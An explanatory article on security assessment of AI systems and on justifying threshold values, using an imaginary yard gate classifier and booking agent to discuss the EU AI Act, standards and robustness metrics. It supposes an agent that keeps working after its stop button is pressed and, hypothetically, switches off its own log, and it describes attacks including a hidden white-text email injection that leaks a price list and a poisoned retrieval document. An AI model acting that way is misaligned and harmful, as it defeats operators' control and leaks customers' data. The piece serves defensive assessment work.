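# Security assessment of AI systems and the justification of threshold values

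## What a security assessment of an AI system is

A security assessment of an AI system is a judgement about whether the system is secure enough for a particular use. An assessor measures how the system behaves under attack and under ordinary disturbance, then compares the results with threshold values, which separate acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. The method comes from the evaluation of conventional software and hardware, where it has been used for decades. Measurement is newer for AI systems, and few laws or standards set thresholds, such as how often an attack may succeed before a system counts as insecure. The organisation that builds the system therefore tends to choose its own thresholds and has to justify them with reasons that an outsider can check.

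### The parties and the chain

A security assessment involves four parties. The *developer* builds or supplies the system and makes claims about its security. The *assessor* checks those claims. The *scheme owner*, often a standards body or an industry association, sets the rules for what to measure, where the grades begin and end, and who may act as assessor. The *regulator* decides which systems need an assessment before they go on sale, and can order failing systems off the market.

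One organisation can hold more than one of these roles, and the most important overlap is when a developer assesses its own system. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a British policy paper, lists developers, firms that deploy AI and specialist third parties as possible assessors. It gives third parties a particular role because they can verify claims independently, but states that they make up a fairly small part of the British market. EU law also leaves much of the assessment to developers. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's 2024 AI Act, lists the kinds of system for which outside assessors can seek official designation. Apart from AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, the list covers only biometric systems. Developers of high-risk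 recruitment or credit-scoring tools assess their own systems.

A security assessment follows the same sequence whoever does it: threat model, indicator, metric, threshold, rating, decision. An imaginary goods yard shows how these steps depend on one another. A camera films the gate, and an image classifier (a program that has learned from example pictures to sort new pictures into classes) opens the gate only for the company's own lorries.

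The *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Here a thief wants to drive a van into the yard, knows that the gate works by camera, and can fix printed panels to the van, but can't access the software or the training pictures. This suggests robustness as the *indicator*, the security property to assess. A robust classifier still answers correctly when someone tampers with what the camera sees. The *metric* measures the indicator. An obvious one is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, with each approach to the gate counted as one attempt. The developer sets the *threshold* at 5%. The assessor drives a disguised van up to the gate 200 times, with various panels, and gets in 6 times, a rate of 3%. Under the scheme's rules, a rate of up to 1% gets a high *rating* and a rate between 1% and 5% a basic one, so the gate's rating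 is basic. The yard manager then makes the *decision* to accept the basic rating for the daytime, when a guard sits by the gate, and to switch the classifier off at night.

Nothing so far explains the 5%. If each approach succeeds with probability *p*, and the approaches are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* approaches is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.05 that comes to 14% over three approaches and 64% over twenty. So the threshold is defensible if the gate locks after three refusals and calls the guard, and hard to defend if the thief can keep trying until morning. (Independence is a generous assumption, too. A thief who finds a panel that works will use it again.)

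Later steps in the chain also don't correct an error made near the start. Suppose the thief has a cousin at the firm that labels the training pictures. The measured 3% is still accurate, but it is no longer an answer to the yard manager's question.

### Processes, products and behaviour

A supplier who tells the yard manager that the gate system "has passed an assessment" could mean quite different things, depending on what the assessor looked at.

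The assessment might instead have covered the supplier's own organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI work. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes standards of this type as specifying organisational processes and deliberately leaving the technical side open. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify such management systems. Passing an ISO/IEC 42001 audit means that the auditor found suitable procedures and evidence that people follow them. A company could hold the certificate and still sell a classifier that lets every disguised van through, though an auditor might raise the problem at the next audit.

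The assessor might instead have evaluated a product. Common Criteria is a long-standing international scheme for evaluating IT products, and it also scores how much effort an attack needs. The developer sets out the product's security claims in a document, and a laboratory checks them to a stated depth. A pass means that the claims held, at that depth, for one version in one configuration. If the document covers login, software updates and audit logs but not printed panels, the gate controller can pass without anyone holding a panel up to the camera.

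The remaining kind of assessment is a test of the model's behaviour, like the 200 approaches to the gate. A pass means that the metric stayed on the right side of the threshold for the attacks and model version tested. The test does not cover the supplier's procedures or the lock on the control cabinet. International standards are least developed for this kind of assessment. Portail Qualité's sheet lists the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI as still under development in July 2026, along with ISO/IEC 42007, which is meant to guide people who design assessment schemes for AI systems.

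Only a test of behaviour can produce an attack success rate, so most of the difficulty with thresholds arises in that kind of assessment. The other two kinds still affect whether the rate can be relied on. Without orderly procedures, nobody can be sure that the version on sale is the version that passed, and without a product evaluation, an attacker may be able to bypass the tested behaviour through a weakness elsewhere in the product.

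### Why learned systems are harder to assess

Very little of how an assessor tests ordinary software applies to the classifier. With ordinary software, the assessor can start from a specification. Suppose the yard's old barrier compared a card number with a list. A tester could read the comparison in the code, try numbers on and off the list, and expect the same results the next day.

An AI system that tells lorries from vans has no line of code describing a lorry. It relies on numerical weights derived from pictures during training, so reading the code reveals little, and anyone who can alter those pictures can alter the system's behaviour without touching the program. Data can also change a system after its assessment. Paul and Nandy give the example of a chatbot that looks up documents to advise on creditworthiness. Three weeks after the assessment, the operator rebuilds the document index,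 and the rate of made-up content on questions in the chatbot's field rises from 4% to 9%. The model's weights have not changed, and nobody reassesses the system.

An AI system's outputs can vary between trials. A text generator usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. An image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same file, but a camera never produces the same file twice, because conditions such as rain, headlights and dirt on the lens change the image. A single successful trial therefore proves little, and the assessor has to estimate a success rate.

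AI systems also lack a complete specification. Every picture the gate sees has a right answer, but nobody can list all the pictures. For a text generator, even the right answer is often unclear. Its output space is unbounded, as Paul and Nandy point out, and two very different replies may both be acceptable. The assessor needs a rule for what counts as a failure before counting any, and two assessors with different rules will report different failure rates for the same system.

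In conventional software, developers treat a failed test as a bug to fix and aim for zero failures. Learned systems rarely reach that target, and when some failures are certain to remain, someone has to decide how many are tolerable.

### Article 15 and the word "appropriate"

Article 15 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness ..." and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers ("providers" in the Act) must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article lists the attacks to guard against, but gives no number for any of them: poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and exploitation of flaws in the model. It also requires the European Commission to encourage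 the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, narrows "appropriate" a little by tying it to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The article itself sets different standards for faults and attacks. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, which seems to require developers to keep improving it for as long as they can. Protective measures against attackers must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, which allows developers to stop once the remaining risk is small. A developer who writes one justification for both standards will probably get one of them wrong. However, the legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) finds that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions of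 performance.

A single threshold in the law would have been worse than the vague provisions, because a value that suits one system would be wrong for another. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises the provisions for setting general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds, which leaves developers with a heavy burden of interpretation and a risk of arbitrary choices. But the paper's own examples show how much requirements vary. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it also blocks harmless clips. A shoplifting detector may tolerate false alarms if it catches most thieves. Resistance to deliberate manipulation is crucial for a self-driving car but may hardly matter when forecasting the spread of a virus. The threshold therefore has to be set by someone who knows how the system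 will be used.

The law cannot excuse the person who sets a threshold from explaining the choice. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns that article of the Act into yes-or-no checks, including whether robustness test reports exist and someone has recorded them. A developer can truthfully answer yes with a report showing that the gate opened for half the vans. Paul and Nandy point out that a pass/fail test of an "appropriate" level requires somebody to pick a number, and that nobody can audit the claim of compliance if that number is an unexplained constant in a script. They propose declaring every threshold, justifying it against the Act's wording and recording it with the result.

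A high-risk AI system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the product's EU declaration of conformity covers them. The rule doesn't cover Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements. It comes from Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the July 2026 amendment only repeats it in the AI Act to make it more visible.

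### When the duties apply

Article 15 doesn't yet apply. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Paul and Nandy give, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. For machinery, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

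Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Developers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. If a developer retrains its software every few weeks, the exemption depends largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change, so a developer planning to rely on it would benefit from settling that question early.

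### Where the harmonised standards stand

According to the amending regulation, the postponement is partly due to late standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. A system that conforms to it is presumed to conform with the part of the law it covers, which can spare the developer much of the work of arguing that the system complies. This presumption requires more than publication of the standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the text against the Act and then, if satisfied, submits it for reference in the Official Journal.

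The Commission made its request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. In the autumn of 2025 they adopted a fast track, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition, which saves time but leaves known objections unresolved in the first edition.

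The only harmonised standard in force is EN 18286, which covers quality management under Article 17 of the Act. It came out in July 2026 and is the subject of CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard's reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Because EN 18286 concerns an organisation's processes, a developer looking for a robustness threshold will get no presumption of conformity from it.

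This affects who does the assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. For products that contain high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if harmonised standards, or common specifications used instead, cover every requirement in the part of the Act that includes Article 15 but not Article 17. If no more standards or specifications appear before August 2028, these manufacturers will need an outside assessor.

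More standards are being drafted. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity for AI systems, both went to enquiry in May 2026, and a draft on accuracy appears in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Of these, *prEN 18282* bears most directly on security, and its publication is planned for 12 January 2027. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about three months after publication. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard would appear there in spring 2027, well before the December deadline, but the record on deadlines so far is poor. Outsiders also have few ways to follow progress, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission in November 2026.

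It is unclear whether prEN 18282 will contain usable numbers. According to its summary, it will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately meets a security goal. These could be attack success rates or a checklist. In 2025, Tamponi and colleagues judged that the planned standards aimed to cover all sectors at once and lacked the detail that particular uses need. A developer with a system due on the market in December 2027 would be prudent to start working out its own thresholds now.

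## Setting the scope and defining the four indicators

The developer first decides what counts as part of the system, because the results won't cover attacks that enter through an excluded part. This is fairly easy for the classifier at the yard gate, but harder for a booking assistant that the same yard might buy. The assistant is an *agent*, a program in which a language model picks actions and carries them out with software tools. It reads emails from hauliers, looks up delivery rules in a searchable set of documents (a *retrieval store*), opens customers' files and sends replies. A clerk can follow a log of its actions and press a stop button.

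### Drawing the boundary

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, defines the scope of an assessment starting from the model. The model and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs make up the "AI component". The "embedding" is the ordinary software that feeds the component, monitors it and acts on its outputs. Together they form the application, which an assessor examines as a whole in a given use. For pedestrian detection in a self-driving car, for example, the application includes the software that checks the detections for consistency but not the route planner.

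The catalogue suits the gate better than the booking assistant, since it normally assumes a single AI component and leaves aside how several would interact. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute and two US security agencies, describes an agent system as typically at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools, possibly with several sub-agents. For the booking assistant, the developer would write down:

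- the model, with its version and settings
- the data that shaped the model, and the data that reach it in use (here, the emails)
- the retrieval store, and everyone who can add a document to it
- the tools, and what each one has permission to do (can the assistant open every customer's file, or only the sender's?)
- the people, here the clerk with the stop button and whoever edits the assistant's instructions

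The developer cannot control some parts of the system, such as the mail server. The developer can leave these parts outside the boundary if they record an assumption about them, for instance that the server delivers messages unaltered. An assessor can then challenge that assumption. If the document never mentions the mail server, nobody can tell whether the developer thought about it.

### Assets and attackers

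The next step is to list what is worth protecting. Ekeh's *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems* separates system assets from business assets. System assets are technical components, such as the model, the training system and the interface that takes inputs. Business assets, such as training data and intellectual property, depend on those components. The distinction is useful because attackers often compromise one asset to reach another. For example, someone who tricks the assistant through its email interface may want a customer's price list.

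Ekeh scored eight language-model systems on how much of a list of security requirements their documented designs covered. All eight scored below 40%, then rose above 60% when the evaluation included additional security controls. These scores measure only coverage, and an attacker may still get past the controls even when all of them are present.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides a usable structure for the threat model. It classifies an attack by the stage at which it happens (training or deployment) and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. Capabilities range from altering training data or source code to only sending queries and reading the answers. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, while in a black-box attack they know little or nothing.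 Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, but testers use white-box attacks to find out how a system performs in the worst case. The taxonomy's white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the defences.

A threat model for the booking assistant might describe two attackers. A competitor wants a customer's price list, can send any number of emails and read the replies, and doesn't know which model the assistant uses. A temporary clerk wants to move a friend's lorries up the queue, can add documents to the retrieval store, and has read the assistant's instructions. The developer should also name the attackers it has left out, such as the yard's own system administrator. Accidental causes of failure, such as rain and dirt, need a separate list because they have no objective.

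### Four definitions

The indicators need definitions tight enough for two assessors to file the same event in the same place:

- *Integrity*: only people and processes with the authority to do so can change the system's parts, its stored data or the instructions it follows.
- *Robustness*: the system, with its parts unaltered, keeps performing its task to the required level when accidents or attackers disturb its inputs or operating conditions, within a stated range.
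- *Confidentiality*: information that the system holds or can reach goes only to people and processes entitled to it.
- *Controllability*: an authorised person or another authorised system can see what state the system is in, intervene, and bring it to a safe state in time to prevent harm.

The published sources differ in how broadly they use these terms. ISO/IEC 22989 is the international vocabulary standard for AI, and the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059 adapts ISO/IEC 25010, a general model of software quality, to AI systems. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers only controllability.

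| Indicator | ISO/IEC standards | NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) | Fraunhofer catalogue (Poretschkin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 25010, which 25059 extends: no unauthorised changes to programs or data. Part of security | An attacker makes the system work against its intended objectives, including through altered inputs | Nobody falsifies the data the application needs to operate. Part of safety and security |
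| Robustness | 22989: performance holds under any circumstances. 25059: correctness holds under any circumstances. Part of reliability | The ability to withstand security and privacy attacks | Correct handling of corrupted or manipulated inputs that the component should be able to process. Part of reliability |
| Confidentiality | 25010: only authorised people have access to data. Part of security | "Privacy": no leaks of training data or of details of the model | Protection of personal data and business information. Part of data protection |
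| Controllability | 22989: a person or other outside agent can intervene. TS 8200 adds observing the system's state, changing it and transferring control | No category | Division of tasks between people and the application, under autonomy and control. Safe shutdown comes under functional safety |

The disagreement over integrity is the most likely to cause trouble. When a thief disguises a van with printed panels and the gate opens, Vassilev and colleagues would call it an integrity violation, because the attacker has forced the system to produce the result they wanted. Poretschkin and colleagues would call it a robustness failure and classify it under reliability, along with errors caused by noisy images. A supplier who follows Poretschkin's catalogue could therefore report no integrity failures, while an assessor who follows Vassilev's taxonomy finds six in the same test log. Separating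 integrity and robustness makes practical sense because the remedies differ, since access controls protect the training pictures from tampering but do nothing about a printed panel.

The ISO/IEC definition of robustness is too broad to test, since no laboratory can try "any circumstances". The catalogue's definition is narrower and more useful. It covers only inputs that the component should handle, while a separate risk area deals with catching all others. The taxonomy extends the term to include whether a model leaks its training data.

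The difference over confidentiality is mostly about vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers who study attacks on AI tend to use "privacy" even for the theft of a model's weights, where conventional security specialists would say "confidentiality".

The sources disagree about who is in control and where controllability belongs. ISO/IEC 25059 puts a user's ability to intervene under usability and an operator's ability to intervene to prevent harm under security. The British standards body BSI, in its case for a controllability standard, treats intervention as a transfer of control to a person or another external agent, and wants designers to decide in advance at which points a transfer must be possible. A stop button could fall under two chapters of the Fraunhofer catalogue, so an assessor who works through only one may miss it.

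Availability, which means that users get timely and reliable service, isn't one of the four indicators, and the sources classify it differently. The NIST taxonomy lists it with integrity and privacy as one of the three main things an attacker can violate in a predictive system. The catalogue puts it in the same risk area as integrity, and ISO/IEC 25010 puts it under reliability. Of the four indicators, it fits best under robustness, because performance drops to zero during an outage. The developer then has to include a minimum level of service in the required performance. If someone causes the outage by corrupting the model or its data, it also counts against integrity. Flooding a web server with traffic is a problem for conventional IT security. Where an outage alone could injure someone, availability should have its own threshold.

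### Deciding which indicators matter

Testing every indicator in depth would waste effort on some systems. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore begin with a *protection requirements analysis*, a method taken from Germany's baseline scheme for IT security. For each dimension of trustworthiness, the developer rates the damage a malfunction or breach could do as low, medium or high. The four indicators fall mainly under four of the catalogue's six dimensions: robustness under reliability, integrity under safety and security, confidentiality under data protection, and controllability under autonomy and control.

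For safety and security, a low requirement means that a malfunction could cause medium financial damage at worst, as in the catalogue's example of a program that composes music. A medium requirement means that the application can't directly injure anyone but could cause high financial damage, for example if a warehouse system unloads goods at the wrong height. A high requirement applies, for example, when manipulation of an application could lead to the wrong medical treatment. "High" financial damage is a different sum for a haulage yard than for a bank, so the developer should write down the figure.

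If the result for a dimension is low, the developer does not need to assess it further, because the scale measures potential damage regardless of likelihood. When the worst possible malfunction would do little harm, even a system that fails on every attempt poses no significant risk, so no attack success rate would change the decision to use it. If the result is medium or high, the developer must examine each risk area within the dimension, set objectives, and justify a target for each metric.

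The result for reliability can never be low. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if wrong outputs had no consequences, a program producing random outputs could do the job, and there would be no need to assess the system at all. Robustness is therefore always in scope. Functional safety, the prevention of accidents when the application malfunctions, is also an exception. The developer must examine it even after a low result for safety and security if related measures for catching errors in the model are in place.

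A low result needs closer checking than a high one because it removes tests. The catalogue requires a detailed justification for whichever level the developer picks. A developer could reach "low" by mistake in at least two ways. One is to count protective measures too early, for example by calling the gate low-risk because a guard stands next to it. The guard is a reason to tolerate a higher failure rate later, but doesn't reduce the loss if a load is stolen. The other is to keep an old result after the system's boundary has changed. The music program has a low requirement on its own, but probably not once its owner lets it read and send email.

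### From attack classes to indicators

The analysis shows which indicators to test, and a taxonomy of attacks helps to decide which attacks to test them with. NIST is revising its taxonomy, and on 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft, SP 2400-102, for comment until 18 December. The draft calls AI systems "SI systems", short for "Super Intelligence", which is NIST's current term for all AI, regardless of capability. It focuses on attacks against agents and adds a separate index for them. Until NIST finalizes the draft, the March 2025 edition is a more stable basis for a mapping, and the main classes in its index fit the four indicators as follows.

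| Attack class | What the attacker does | Main indicator | Also check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | Robustness | |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends queries that slow or exhaust the system | Robustness (availability) | |
| Data, targeted and backdoor poisoning | Plants or alters training examples, sometimes with a hidden trigger | Integrity | Robustness, if service fails |
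| Model poisoning | Changes the model's parameters, directly or through a supplier | Integrity | Robustness, if service fails |
| Membership inference, reconstruction, data extraction | Finds out whether a record was in the training data, or recovers the data | Confidentiality | |
| Model extraction, prompt extraction | Obtains details of the model or its hidden instructions | Confidentiality | |
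| Direct prompt injection | Types text that gets the model past its developer's limits | Robustness | Confidentiality |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that the system reads | Integrity | Confidentiality; robustness, if service fails |

The two kinds of prompt injection have different main indicators because the people giving the instructions have different authority. A user has the authority to instruct the assistant, so the test is whether the developer's limits hold under pressure. The sender of an incoming email has no such authority. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev et al., 2025) lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. This is reasonable because the term describes how an attacker gets in, while the harm depends on what the attacker does next. A notice published with that document reports an error on one of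 the index pages, so class numbers copied from the index should be checked against the notice.

The table has no row for loss of control because the 2025 taxonomy covers attacks, and a system can ignore its operator without being attacked. A developer who bases tests on the taxonomy alone will therefore not test the stop button.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the competitor sends an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to attach another customer's price list to its reply. The assistant does so. Confidentiality has failed, because the file reached someone with no right to it. Integrity has failed too, because the assistant followed instructions from a person with no authority to give them.

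Both failures should be recorded, but adding their rates would count the same event twice. Suppose an assessor sends 500 such emails, and the assistant obeys the hidden instruction in 20 cases and leaks a file in 15 of those. The integrity failure rate is 20/500, or 4%, and the confidentiality failure rate is 15/500, or 3%. Adding them gives 7%, although only 4% of the emails caused any failure. The simplest safeguard is a log with one row per attempt and one column per indicator. The assessor can then calculate each indicator's rate from its own column and any overall rate by counting the rows with at least one failure, and can count the cost of a leaked price list once.

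Separate columns also show where a defence would help. Here 15 of the 20 successful hijacks, or 75%, led to a leak. If the yard restricts the file tool to the sender's own records, that share should fall sharply, even though the assistant is as easy to hijack as before. (Some assessors would file the hijack under robustness, since the hostile text arrived as an input. That is defensible if they fix the rule before the test and keep to it.)

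The second case is a poisoned document. The temporary clerk adds a page to the retrieval store stating that a friend's firm has priority at every dock, and the assistant applies the rule as written. A test of the model alone would find nothing wrong. The failure is visible only if the boundary includes the store and the developer has distinguished permission to add documents, which the clerk had, from authority to set dock priorities. Classifying the attack by name doesn't help much either. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as control over part of the training data, which the clerk never touched. The page would have been an indirect prompt injection if it had contained a command to the assistant instead of a false rule.

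One such page might corrupt 300 replies before anyone notices. Counting this as 300 successful attacks would exaggerate how often the clerk got past the defences, and counting it as one would understate the damage. The log should count successful attacks both by document planted and by reply affected.

In the third case, the assistant resists every hostile email in the test. Then the yard manager enters the wrong date in the delivery rules, and the assistant starts confirming bookings for a day when the yard is closed. The clerk presses stop, but the assistant keeps working through its queue for another 40 minutes. Only controllability has failed, and more robustness would not have helped. Nobody attacked the assistant, the manager had the authority to edit the rules, and no information leaked.

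The developer also has to define what stopping means. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that a robot vacuum cleaner can simply switch off, while a driverless vehicle may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals. For the booking assistant, a safe state might mean sending nothing more and giving the clerk a list of the bookings to undo.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a related term, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. "Uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator or an attacker directed the agent to do. The leaked price list is therefore not a control incident, but it would be one if the assistant, unprompted, switched off its own log to get through the queue faster. Hijacked agents are thus counted separately from disobedient ones. The term "control incident" is narrower than controllability,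 which also covers a stop button that doesn't work, whoever the agent is obeying. If the clerk presses stop during the price-list leak and the assistant keeps sending files, the log still has one row for that attempt, with a failure marked under controllability as well.

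## Measuring robustness

A robustness figure is only useful when reported with the disturbances it covers. For example, a vehicle classifier at a yard gate may work well in rain but still mistake a van with a printed panel for a lorry.

### The form of a robustness claim

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) divide a robustness claim into four parts. The *target* is what has to stay stable, usually the system's performance. The *modifier* is what changes, such as the images from a camera. The *domain* is the range of changes the claim covers, and the *tolerance* is how much the target may change. The target is robust if no change to the modifier within the domain changes the target by more than the tolerance.

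For the gate, a complete claim might read: "The classifier correctly sorts at least 97% of the lorries and vans that approach in daylight when the weather is dry, and that share falls by no more than 2 percentage points in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour." An assessor could plan a test that might prove this claim false. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the phrase "robust to dissimilar inputs" as too vague. No test could disprove a claim worded that way, because the developer could dismiss any failure by replying that the input was too dissimilar.

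Tamponi and colleagues also compare two studies of medical image classifiers to show how much the choice of disturbance matters. One study tested a kidney cancer detector against six kinds of attack. The other trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both measured how well the classifier distinguished positive from negative cases before and after the change. The result for one problem would not help a hospital that was worried about the other.

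The basic procedure is the same in either case. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a report from a European standards body, suggests repeating the ordinary correctness tests under each adverse influence and checking that the results stay within the tolerance. Because assessors cannot test every change in the domain, they can average over a sample of changes, search for the most damaging ones, or try to prove that no change of a given size does any damage.

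### Accuracy under natural corruption

Average accuracy is usually enough to measure robustness to accidental disturbances. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test set of photographs with added noise, fog, frost and similar damage. The simplest metric is accuracy on the damaged photographs, averaged over all types and severities of damage. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) uses that average in its public ranking of robust image classifiers.

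*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) defines a more elaborate score, which covers 15 types of corruption at five severities each. For each type, the tester adds up the model's error rates at the five severities and divides the sum by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an early neural network. If a model's error rates add up to 170% and AlexNet's to 340%, the corruption error is 0.5. The final score is the mean over the 15 types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the mean, but it also makes the score unsuitable as a threshold for the gate, because the yard manager needs to know how many lorries the gate will turn away in fog, not how the model's errors compare with AlexNet's.

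Developers also need to check the severity levels against local conditions. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest level of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object completely. A developer could instead record the gate through a winter and test on those pictures. The model must not train on the test corruptions, or the result will show only that it has learned to handle those corruptions.

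### Accuracy under attack

An average over random disturbances is a poor measure of robustness to attackers, who look for the change that does the most harm. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong, usually in a way that would not mislead a person. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes two metrics. *Robust accuracy* is the share of the whole test set that the model still gets right under attack. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under attack, counting only those it got right beforehand.

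Whether a system passes can depend on whether the limit applies to its attack success rate or to its error rate under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models that developers had trained to resist attacks. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly. Its attack success rate is therefore (93.6 − 75.28) / 93.6, or 19.6%, while its error rate on attacked pictures is 24.7%. It would meet a 20% limit on attack success rate but exceed a 20% limit on error rate.

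Training a model to resist attacks tends to make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. A threshold for robustness therefore needs to be paired with one for accuracy on unaltered inputs, without which a system that rejected every input would get a perfect score.

#### Perturbation limits and 8/255

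Both metrics depend on how much the attacker may change. Image researchers often limit the largest change to any colour value, called the ℓ∞ norm of the change. Digital pictures usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range.

This limit became a convention largely because researchers reused earlier values. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, credits Madry and colleagues with setting the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark at 8/255. Croce and colleagues kept that value for RobustBench and used 4/255 for ImageNet. They took both limits from earlier researchers, who had chosen them so that no permitted change should alter an image's true label.

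That reasoning is only partly right. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people pictures that an attack had altered within the 8/255 limit. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, and that human accuracy levels off near 90%. A developer who promised 95% robust accuracy on this test would therefore be promising better than human performance. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) also found that changes at this limit were visible on close inspection in a minority of pictures, though one measure of visual similarity rated them comparable to a minor crop.

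The more serious problem for a security assessment is that real attackers don't keep to such limits. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) finds that the standard rules are hard to connect to what attackers can realistically do. The 8/255 limit rules out the thief's printed panel, which changes one part of the picture completely and leaves the rest alone. The limit is useful for comparing models tested under the same rules, but an assessment of the yard needs a limit on the size, number and position of panels.

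#### Static and adaptive attacks

The reported figure also depends on the quality of the attack. Croce and colleagues explain that exact robust accuracy is generally infeasible to compute, so testers run an attack and get an upper bound, because a better attack might find failures that the first one missed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 60.44% under one attack and 48.10% under another for the same defended CIFAR-10 model, with the limit at 8/255 in both cases.

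RobustBench reduces this problem by using AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Talluri reports that when AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

AutoAttack is a *static* test, because it applies the same procedure to every model. An *adaptive* test uses attacks designed against the particular defence. Some defences defeat the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. For example, many attacks rely on the model's gradient, which indicates how small changes to the input affect the model's error, and a defence can hide the gradient without removing the weakness. RobustBench therefore excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each input. A developer whose system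 has any of these properties needs adaptive testing before making any claim about its robustness.

For other systems, a static test is a good way to compare two versions, since the conditions stay the same. It is weaker evidence of robustness against an attacker who has studied the defence. Croce and colleagues accept this limitation. They flag results that look unreliable and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

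### Certified robustness

Even the best attack can't show that no successful attack exists. Certification tries to prove this for a given input, by calculating a distance within which no change can alter the model's answer. Some methods trace the range of possible values through every layer of the model, which takes a lot of computing time and memory. *Randomized smoothing* works with almost any classifier, and has four steps:

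1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy and take the most common answer as the result.
3. Estimate pA, a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and pB, an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up.
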